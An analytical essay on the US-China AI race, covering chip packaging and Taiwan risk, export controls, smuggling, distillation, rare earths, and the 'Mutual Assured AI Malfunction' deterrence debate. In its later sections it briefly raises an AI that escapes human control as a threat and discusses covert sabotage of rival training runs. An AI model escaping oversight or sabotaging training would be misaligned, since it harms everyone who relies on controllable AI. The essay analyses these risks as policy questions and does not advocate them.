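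Packaging limits the supply of AI chips more than wafer production does. TSMC made its first Nvidia GB300 processors in Arizona in July 2026, but still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). TSMC has begun early work on a packaging plant in Arizona, which it plans to open by 2029 (Reuters, 2026, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*). It has also signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in the state (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). For now, though, TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced packaging. CNA (2026), Taiwan's national news agency, cites a New York Times report that this has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than ever.

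By a rough calculation, the Arizona factory's 360,000 wafers a year would be enough for about 7 million of Nvidia's largest processors if it made nothing else and each wafer yielded 20 working ones. Domino Theory puts American production in 2025 at only about 4 million top-end AI chips. Arizona could not switch over completely or at once, because it also has to serve Apple and other customers and relies on Taiwan for research and some of its engineers. But its wafers could probably keep American AI supplied at something like the 2025 rate if there were somewhere to package them. The window therefore depends less on how many factories TSMC builds than on when packaging plants open, which current plans suggest will be around 2029.

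### If Taiwan's output stopped, how long would China need to catch up?

A halt in Taiwan's chip supply would leave America with the chips it already has, and China would have to close the gap with its own factories.

Domino Theory also puts China's 2025 production at the equivalent of about 160,000 top-end chips, one twenty-fifth of the American total. Suppose the United States has 8 million top-end chips installed, two years' supply at the 2025 rate, and China has one-eleventh as many, about 730,000. Anthropic cites that eleven-to-one ratio for a future with tighter controls. Suppose also that no chips wear out, that China gets no more from abroad, and that its factories make 160,000 in the first year after the halt.

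China would then need this long to match the American stock:

| China's output after the halt | If America gets no new chips | If Arizona supplies 4 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 160,000 a year | 45 years | never |
| Grows by 50% a year | 8 years | 13 years |
| Doubles every year | 5½ years | 8 years |

The middle column is closer to the situation today. The right-hand column is a rough picture of the 2030s, once Arizona has enough packaging.

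Other assumptions change these numbers, but not enough to make a quick catch-up plausible. Doubling both starting stocks adds about a year to the figure in the bottom row of the middle column. If a tenth of each side's chips failed every year, the three figures in that column would fall to about 16, 6½ and 5 years.

Even in the fastest case, the United States would have time to recover before China caught up. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years to build, and Intel and Samsung already have advanced factories outside Taiwan. Recovery would take longer if TSMC's engineers and suppliers were trapped in a war zone, but China would catch up only if the United States made almost no progress for more than five years.

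Beijing might settle for less than parity, however. If China's output stays flat and Taiwan keeps producing for America at the 2025 rate, America will have about 18 times as much compute as China after five years. If Taiwan's output stops at the start of that period, America will have about 5 times as much. A government that mainly wants to prevent a decisive lead could see that reduction as a large gain, even though China would still be far behind.

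How much China would gain from an attack that halted Taiwan's chip production depends on when AGI arrives. If American labs could build AGI with the chips they already have, the attack would come too late. The labs could keep improving their methods on the same hardware, and a wartime government might merge their data centres into one project. If AGI is a decade or more away, America would have time to rebuild its chip supply. The attack would help China most if AGI is still several years off and needs far more compute than America has installed. Beijing would have to be fairly confident about both the timing and the compute needed to start a war over chips.

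### What China would lose

The calculation leaves out the damage a war would do to China. War would probably cut off its supplies of foreign chipmaking machines, spare parts and memory, so even expecting its chip output to stay flat could be optimistic.

The factories could also become targets. After a Chinese strike on TSMC, Washington would have little reason to spare SMIC, whose plants are within reach of American missiles. If both countries lost their main supplier, their existing stocks of chips would matter most, and America's stock is much larger.

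The rest of China's economy needs chips too. An American government commission, cited by Defense Priorities, found that Chinese firms made only 5.9 percent of the chips China used in 2020, when the official target was 40 percent. That share has probably risen since, but China still makes a large part of the world's electronics and would be short of parts without Taiwan's chips. Ben Thompson's claim that China has become less dependent on TSMC is convincing for AI chips but weaker for the economy as a whole.

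Taiwan matters to Beijing for more than its chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that the party has staked its legitimacy on eventually controlling the island. A strike meant only to slow American AI would wreck the economy of a place Beijing claims, kill people it calls compatriots, and might not settle who governs them. That makes a war fought purely over chips unlikely. Chips are more likely to affect the timing of an attack if Beijing is already leaning toward using force for political reasons.

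There is little sign that Chinese leaders think about TSMC the way these American analysts do. Ben Thompson, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick all work out what would be rational for Beijing, but none quotes a Chinese official making the argument. The nearest thing in Domino Theory's account came the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, when the Chinese embassy posted that a Chinese satellite system was watching the Hsinchu science park where TSMC has its headquarters. The post addressed Taiwanese "separatist forces", but Domino Theory reads it as a hint about chips too, since chips had been up for discussion at the summit.

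The argument also fails if Xi shares Di Dongsheng's view that the American AI boom is a bubble.

### Would selling chips to China make war less likely?

If the danger is that China would have nothing to lose if TSMC stopped production, selling China chips made by TSMC should reduce it. Ben Thompson supports such sales, and in January 2026 he welcomed the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. The administration had a different reason. According to Domino Theory, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump that every dollar Chinese firms spent on Nvidia was a dollar they would not spend on Huawei.

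Anthropic opposes selling advanced American chips to China. Its *2028* paper argues that a shortage of compute is the main thing holding Chinese labs back, and quotes a Chinese executive who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It also argues that a close race would make labs in both countries release models without proper safety checks, so a long American lead would be safer for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that selling the H200 to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jake Sullivan, who designed the Biden administration's export controls, argues that if China's main problem is a lack of computing power, selling it chips solves that problem.

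Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, and it may be right once that lead exists. Ben Thompson describes a risk that comes earlier, while China can see the lead coming and can still act against it. Anthropic's paper does not discuss a Chinese attack on Taiwan in that period.

In the same model, China would gain ground by stopping Taiwan's chip production unless it could buy at least about 770,000 top-end chips a year made there, nearly a fifth of what America produced in 2025. This assumes that China's own output stays flat and that the sales don't reduce America's supply. If China could buy 1 million a year, America would have about four times as much compute as China after five years of peace, but about five times as much after a halt in production, so an attack would leave China further behind than peace would.

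If China's own output doubled every year, the break-even point would rise to about 2.8 million. This supports the other half of Ben Thompson's plan, a ban on chipmaking machines, because the more chips China can make for itself, the more America would have to sell it to preserve China's interest in TSMC's survival. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on the machines and their maintenance, so the two sides disagree only about chip sales.

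But at the break-even point, by definition, peaceful sales shrink the American lead by as much as an attack would, so Anthropic is right that the remedy gives away much of the lead. The remedy could still be worthwhile, because both countries would lose far more than chips in a war. Sales below the break-even point might also be enough to deter an attack, since Beijing has many other reasons to avoid a war.

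The remedy also needs Beijing's cooperation, and so far Beijing has been wary. In 2025 Chinese regulators pressed companies to justify buying Nvidia's weakened H20 chip, and the government banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres. This was partly a reaction to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of keeping China addicted to inferior American chips. Chinese commentators understand the policy's purpose and have called the chips "sugar-coated bullets", a Mao-era phrase for tempting offers that weaken the recipient. A cautious Chinese government will try to escape a dependence that Washington can use to restrain it in a crisis.

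Beijing also has reason to doubt American promises after Washington's reversals over the H20. Chinese leaders deciding whether to preserve TSMC would have to believe that they could still buy its chips in five years, when the United States might have AGI and less reason to bargain. Export licences cannot solve this commitment problem.

The H200 rules show how hard it is to give Beijing a stake in TSMC through limited chip sales. Domino Theory reports that the rules cap exports at half of American volume, require Chinese buyers to disclose their cloud customers to Washington, and route every shipment through an American testing laboratory. No large shipments had followed when its essay appeared in early 2026. Sales that small give Beijing little reason to care about TSMC. Sales of a few hundred thousand chips a year would noticeably help Chinese labs, but on these assumptions China would still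 have more compute relative to America after a halt in TSMC's production than in peacetime.

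## How China can respond without force

Beijing could let the United States lead and follow close behind. Martin Chorzempa says Chinese labs already see themselves as fast followers, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a national strategy built on the same idea. On this account, China expects catching up in chip production to take about ten years. Until then, it accepts somewhat worse models but uses smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep the lag at one or two years instead of four or five. It hopes to make up for the lag by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States.

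The essay dates from 2025 and draws mostly on personal conversations, so it can't show what the Politburo has decided, but it fits the AI Plus programme and Di Dongsheng's picture of AI as a craftsman. A government with this strategy could admit that China won't close the gap for years and still see no reason to interfere, because it wouldn't consider being a year behind dangerous.

### Chinese chips

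Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main hope of managing without Nvidia. SMIC, which makes them, has to print their finest layers in several passes because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each pass must line up with the one before, and each ruins some chips. If each pass ruined 3% of the chips, four passes would ruin about 11%.

Huawei is improving its designs quickly. It will release the training version of its Ascend 960 nine months early, but admits that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Memory is also still a problem. As of November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei ships its own but doesn't name the source, so outsiders can't tell how secure the supply is. Anthropic cites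 an analysis in which Huawei still loses ground to Nvidia, with its total compute output falling from 4% of Nvidia's to 2% in 2027.

DeepSeek gave the best evidence so far that these chips are useful. In December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware, and said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial traffic from real users. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the system then generated about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each of them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds that the system could reuse earlier work for most of the input text, which makes any chip look faster.

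The Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend chip had 33% of the throughput of an unnamed competitor's chip for reading prompts and 42% for writing answers. DeepSeek would therefore need two or three Huawei chips to replace one of the competitor's, and Huawei already can't make enough.

DeepSeek's announcement was also about running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one. A company can divide its users among separate groups of chips, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data for weeks without failing. But Huawei's chips can help with training indirectly. Analysts quoted by CFi.CN expect Chinese labs to serve users with Huawei's Ascend chips and save their Nvidia chips for developing models.

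Shan and Patel (2026) explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* why the two companies need each other. DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. That would make DeepSeek harder for Washington to cut off, but it wouldn't give China as much compute as America.

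### Chips abroad and smuggled chips

Chinese labs have made up part of the shortage with American chips, some of which reach China illegally. Anthropic mentions that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At roughly $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 50,000 chips.

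The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected in a forecast quoted by Astral Codex Ten that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. By that estimate, smuggled chips would account for about two-thirds of China's new compute. Nobody can count smuggled chips accurately, but if the estimate is roughly right, customs enforcement affects China's position more than anything Huawei does in a single year.

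Other Chinese companies use chips that stay abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Renting chips this way was legal at the time, but buying them was less clearly so. Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was based.

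The remote-access rule of November 2026 goes further by applying its limit of about 760 H100s to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. Without a licence, a lab that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would have to spread them over more than 130 sites that could not share work. It could still answer users' queries that way, but it could not train a large model. Existing data centres that exceed the limit and have no licence by about 17 February 2027 "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster, so an owner who hopes to buy more American chips has good reason to comply.

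Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab falls further behind the frontier between releases, so doubling the interval would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. China's overall lag would grow by less if other labs released models in between, but they face the same rule. Z.AI, another leading Chinese lab, had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 this year and may now need until early 2027 or longer.

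The sources may have exaggerated, since Chinese companies would like Washington to believe the rule does too much damage, or Beijing to believe they need more help. But the forecast is plausible, and Asian data centres have already begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### Learning from American models

A lab that is behind can skip much of the research by training its model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. American companies object when competitors do it secretly, and Anthropic says Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

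In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said that Moonshot had switched between methods of access to avoid detection and had used Nvidia's banned GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that he made the accusation in a post on X and that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account.

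Distillation probably matters, because Chinese labs slow down when they lose it. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly on American labs' better safeguards. But its developer, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4 in November and says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size. A lab that can do this has skills of its own and would not stop if American companies blocked every suspicious account.

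Even without safeguards, a lab can distil only a model that it can query. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, and labs may keep stronger models entirely to themselves. If an intelligence explosion began inside an American company, the most important models would be the hardest to distil.

Espionage could get around this. A spy could steal a model's weights, which are the model itself, or research notes that show how to build the next one. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. Brundage warns that American labs are years away from keeping out well-resourced spies, which suggests that Beijing could expect to succeed at least sometimes. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and it could run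 far fewer copies than the Americans could. Those copies would soon be out of date if American labs were using the original to help design its successor.

Lax American security therefore reduces the risk of war. If China expects to steal the winning model, it has little reason to bomb the factory that supplies the chips. But theft would create a serious danger of its own, because the thieves might remove any safeguards the model had.

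### Winning on adoption

China might also do better with slightly worse AI by using it more. It starts with an advantage in manufacturing. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Most of these robots are simple and repeat fixed movements, but companies that already build and maintain so many are well placed to add better software.

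Astral Codex Ten imagines an American model a generation ahead that mostly answers questions in a data centre, while an older Chinese one runs factories and flies drones. Anthropic, which wants America to lead on models, warns that faster adoption in China's economy and security forces could outweigh an American lead in intelligence. It notes that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China could also sell cheap AI abroad. TechNode reports that Huawei has begun to offer foreign customers computing on its Ascend 950 chips, despite the shortage at home.

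Adopting AI across the economy requires less American permission than any of China's other options. A factory doesn't need the best model in the world to inspect car parts. But it needs chips to run the model, so widespread adoption competes with research for the same scarce hardware. The plan also depends on AI staying roughly as useful as other industrial technology. Astral Codex Ten argues that a Chinese lead in robots and drones would no longer look impressive if the American model became superintelligent. The essay concludes that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise be less relaxed about a lag of one or two years.

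### Rare earths

In 2025 Beijing found that it could put pressure on Washington directly by restricting exports of rare earths. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of these 17 metals. In April, two days after President Trump announced large tariffs, it began to require an export licence for seven of them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Licensing lets officials slow exports without banning them. In May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets.

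That summer, the United States decided to resume H20 sales, a move Lutnick tied to Chinese materials. It is the clearest case so far of China using its leverage to loosen American chip controls.

The second round was larger. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Nine days later China announced controls on five more rare earths, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. It also claimed authority over products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, as the United States does with chips under its foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

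Trump and Xi settled at a summit in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China paused its October controls for a year. Trump halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the U.S. ownership rule for a year. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Rare earths may have influenced that decision too, but Nvidia had lobbied for it and some of Trump's advisers wanted it anyway.

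Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China never lifted the April 2025 licence requirements. Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi made no progress on the minerals when they met again in September 2026. In November, American negotiators were still urging China to carry out what it had agreed in Busan, according to Acharya and Lawder's *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings* (2026).

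Beijing has since extended its pause on new rare earth controls, but only by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended by two months, to 27 January, its pause on a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. Sales to American military users remain banned (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

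The dates allow a small test of the claim. BIS released the remote-access rule on 15 November, six days after China extended the rare-earth pause. If Beijing thought losing foreign compute was intolerable, it could have let its ban on gallium and the other metals return on 28 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the pause on that ban by two months. Beijing may be saving its response for January, and the short extension means it can still threaten to restore the ban soon. So far, though, it has responded to one of the most serious restrictions on its AI labs by continuing to negotiate.

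China's leverage won't last indefinitely. In late 2025 Treasury Secretary Bessent predicted that China could use it for no more than 12 to 24 months. A year later American officials were still asking for Chinese minerals, so the low end of that range was too optimistic, and the high end probably is too. After China restricted exports to Japan in 2010, Japan took about a decade to cut its dependence on China from roughly 90% to 60%. The United States is spending more and has more help, but new mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and heavier elements such as dysprosium are especially hard to replace. China's leverage will probably last into the late 2020s, but each time Beijing uses it, other countries have another reason to pay for alternatives.

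Withholding rare earths also won't stop an American AI project. A shortage would hurt car makers and weapons manufacturers long before it affected a data centre that already had its chips. China can use the metals to bargain over export controls, but an American government convinced that AGI was months away might accept the shortage and carry on.

### If following stops working

A country that is three months behind and expects to stay there has little reason to start a war over AI. It can see what the leader has built and copy much of it, and it will soon have something similar.

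But the gap in capability can grow even if China stays the same number of months behind. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, a three-month lag now covers as much progress as a six-month lag used to. If AI sped up research tenfold, three months would cover two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic expects the lag to grow too, as AI takes over more of the research. If America has ten times as much compute as China, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, American labs would work about 3.2 times as fast. If China began three months behind, then a year later it would need about 2.4 years at its own pace to reach where the American labs were by then. Even if ten times the compute made research only 1.8 times as fast, the gap would still reach about a year. These figures depend on China learning nothing from American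 models in the meantime, which controls on distillation are meant to ensure.

Beijing could respond peacefully by pooling all of China's chips in a single project. The tenfold figure compares the two countries' total compute, but America's is split among rival labs. If five labs each had a fifth of it, the Chinese project would have half as much compute as each of them. Combining Huawei's chips with several generations of Nvidia's would be difficult, and other users would have to go without. Beijing has not tried this yet, but a government that feared an American breakthrough would surely do so before it risked a nuclear war.

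China's record since 2022 supports the view that it tolerates the race. Washington has repeatedly tightened its controls, and Beijing has responded with subsidies, foreign data centres and trade restrictions rather than force. But Chinese labs have never been far behind in that time, so the record can't show what Beijing would do if they were.

The United States is now trying to put China further behind in AI. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, which is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants and much more than the present gap between public models. Smuggling, remote access and distillation probably explain much of why the present gap is smaller, and Washington and the American labs are trying to stop all three. If they succeed, Beijing will lose one of its best reasons to be patient.

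U.S. and allied success alone might not make Beijing consider force. If Chinese leaders are content to be a year or two behind, they could watch the gap grow and keep installing robots. They would also have to believe the gap was dangerous before they considered force. Some people in China already believe it is. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

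## Sabotage and strikes against a rival's AI projects

If Chinese leaders decided that the American lead was dangerous, they could target the AI projects themselves instead of starting with Taiwan. They could hack a lab, spoil a training run or, in the extreme, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would do this to any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat could help keep the peace. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

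### The forecast and the advice

Their argument is that a rival's survival is at stake whether or not a superintelligence project succeeds, so it has a reason to stop the project either way. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it might be able to disarm its rivals, while an AI that escaped control would threaten everybody. Most explanations of preventive war depend on the weaker state fearing what the stronger one will do with its power. Here, Beijing could fear an American accident even if it completely trusted Washington's intentions.

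Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the Manhattan Project for AI that a commission recommended to Congress in 2024. They describe it as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and easy to see from space, where many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They write that China "would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates".

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as a forecast, and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers. To make the standoff safer, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They also recommend that governments leave their data centres vulnerable. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the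 Soviet Union limited missile defences so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, but hope it would allow time for agreements that both sides can check.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that responses to the paper have confused its forecast with its advice. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The forecast could be right but the advice hopeless, if states sabotage each other in ways that no agreement could contain. The advice could also be right even if Beijing is too relaxed about AI to threaten anyone, but its supporters would then have to make China more worried. Delaney accepts this, and lists it among the policies that follow from preferring MAIM to an American race. Another is to keep cybersecurity at American labs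 below the highest level, so that a frightened rival could spy on them, or sabotage them with software instead of missiles. It is hard to imagine an American president defending either policy in public.

### A ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a series of increasingly serious steps. The lowest step is espionage. The next is covert sabotage, which makes a project fail without revealing that anyone interfered. They cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, as a precedent. The later steps are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

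The lower steps are safer partly because the victim may not notice them. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a lab might blame a poor result on its own mistakes. It would then fix the supposed mistake and carry on, without taking the failure as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to a similar objection that MAIM doesn't need the victim to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless. They are right about attribution, but the victim still has to know that sabotage is a real risk, and a state that wants to prove it will sooner or later have to do something visible.

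Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a deeper objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project because of the threat loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try.

Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage only wrecks the project, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If sabotage also causes the victim a further loss of 100, perhaps because it leads to fighting, a 45% chance is enough to deter. The mild attacks that are least likely to start a war are therefore also the least likely to deter. The threat deters best when it risks the wider conflict that MAIM is supposed to avoid.

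Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it falls short of the stalemate originally promised.

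The threat of sabotage could even make things worse by causing the leading country to hurry. In Tan's "suicide region", also described in a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute think tank, countries already rush to deploy unsafe AI. A government that also expected sabotage would have another reason not to spend an extra six months on testing.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney turned the forecast into three premises and put a number on each:

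1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power (70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (60%).

Multiplied together, these give about 25%.

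In support of the first premise, Delaney expects China to become much more aware of AI in the coming years. An intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, and American labs are too easy to spy on to hide one for that long. He also notes two points against the premise: even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. The calm among Chinese leaders and scholars suggests that 70% is too high for the present leadership. Lowering it to 30% and keeping the other two numbers unchanged gives a product of 11%.

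Concerns about sovereignty support the second premise, since China could not rely on an American promise of good behaviour once nothing could enforce it. Delaney suggests training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept such tight constraints. He also distinguishes between being able to defeat China and having reason to do so, which other writers on decisive advantage tend to overlook. The United States might decide that defeating China was not worthwhile if a few Chinese warheads would survive or if it had more to gain from trade. The main reasons for China to hold back are fear of retaliation and the hope of catching up.

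On the third premise, Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also agree to slow its own AI, which would make a deal easier to accept. But hawks could prevail, or Washington could dismiss the threats as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his second premise, as he defines it, already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that America is delayed and then also backs down. In the remaining 17%, China attacks and America refuses to yield. Some of those cases would end with America rebuilding behind better defences, but these are also the cases most likely to lead to war. Delaney gives no dates for these estimates, and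 all of them assume that the United States is in the lead.

Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but they don't need to be if each number is conditional on the premises before it, because multiplying conditional probabilities is always legitimate. Multiplying is a problem if the last 60% is a guess about how Washington would respond in general, rather than in the circumstances in which China would choose to attack. China would choose when to attack, and Delaney notes that it is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

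A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or hawkish. A cautious one backs down 90% of the time and a hawkish one 30%, so the average is still 60%. China attacks 60% of the time on average, but perhaps not equally often in the two cases:

| When China attacks | America backs down | America doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often against either government | 25% | 17% |
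| 80% against a cautious one, 40% against a hawkish one | 29% | 13% |
| 40% against a cautious one, 80% against a hawkish one | 21% | 21% |

The total chance of an attack is 42% in every row. In the middle row, China attacks when it expects to succeed. In the bottom row, it attacks when it is most afraid, and zero-sum talk from Washington would frighten it. A president who promised to dominate the world with AI would give Beijing the strongest reason to act and would be the least likely to yield. If the three numbers were not conditional, they would be consistent with any answer from zero to 60%.

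Countries other than China might also act. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to than China, since it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt a rival's project nor steal the results. Under MAIM, one sufficiently worried rival is enough to bring about an attack. If three countries each had an independent 20% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one did would be 49%.

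To judge whether such a standoff is desirable, Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Let a good future be worth 100, whoever shares it, and nuclear war and loss of control over AI each be worth 0. Suppose an undisturbed American race has a 50% chance of ending well. Suppose also that if China attacks, there is a 60% chance that America backs down and the two countries slow down together. Otherwise, either the race continues as before or the conflict becomes a nuclear war.

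If the slowdown raises the chance of a good outcome to 80%, the attack leaves the world better off as long as fewer than 90% of American refusals lead to nuclear war. If the slowdown raises it only to 60%, the limit is 30%. People who agree about the risk of war can therefore disagree about MAIM because they differ on how much safer AI would become with more time. The calculation also leaves out deaths in a war that stays conventional.

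### Can a rival see what it would be attacking?

Jason Ross Arnold made the hardest practical objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. (Hendrycks edits the magazine and published a reply there a month later.) Like Brundage, Arnold warns that counts of chips and data centres reveal little about the quality of a rival's algorithms. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised them, even though the U.S. government had been watching Chinese AI for years.

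Spies could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling chips and concluding that it is about to surge ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a new kind of model until it was too late to respond.

False alarms are likely to be the more common mistake because real breakouts are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency would detect this 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. Only about a third of its alarms would be real (4.5% of years, against 9.5% with false alarms). Cutting false alarms to 1% of other years would raise the share of real ones to 83%, but about one alarm in six would still be false, which is a high error rate for a decision to attack a nuclear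 power.

Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than governments can interpret it, and that the work is spread over many labs and sites. More spying would not easily solve this, because the access that lets a spy judge a rival's progress also lets the spy steal the research. A state close to a breakthrough would try to look further behind than it was. Knowing this, a nervous rival might discount reassuring evidence. Each side could then decide to strike first, expecting to be attacked as soon as it looked close to a breakthrough.

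Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. They also say that in most projections an intelligence explosion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They are right that governments would have incomplete information in any race. But MAIM asks them to prepare attacks and announce that they are ready to use them, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. A government with no plan for sabotage might spend the first weeks of a scare asking questions.

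The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help most with this problem. They suggest that AI systems could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether it was breaking the agreed limits, without revealing any secrets. They call the idea speculative, and Arnold points out that such tools might not exist until after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

### Where is the red line?

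Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear trigger, since everyone would notice a nuclear attack. AI progress has no obvious equivalent. Delaney describes how a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line for deterrence at an "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from people doing research with AI's help, as they do now. They write that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation by itself. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, so rivals would notice it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that openness could make it possible to agree on earlier lines.

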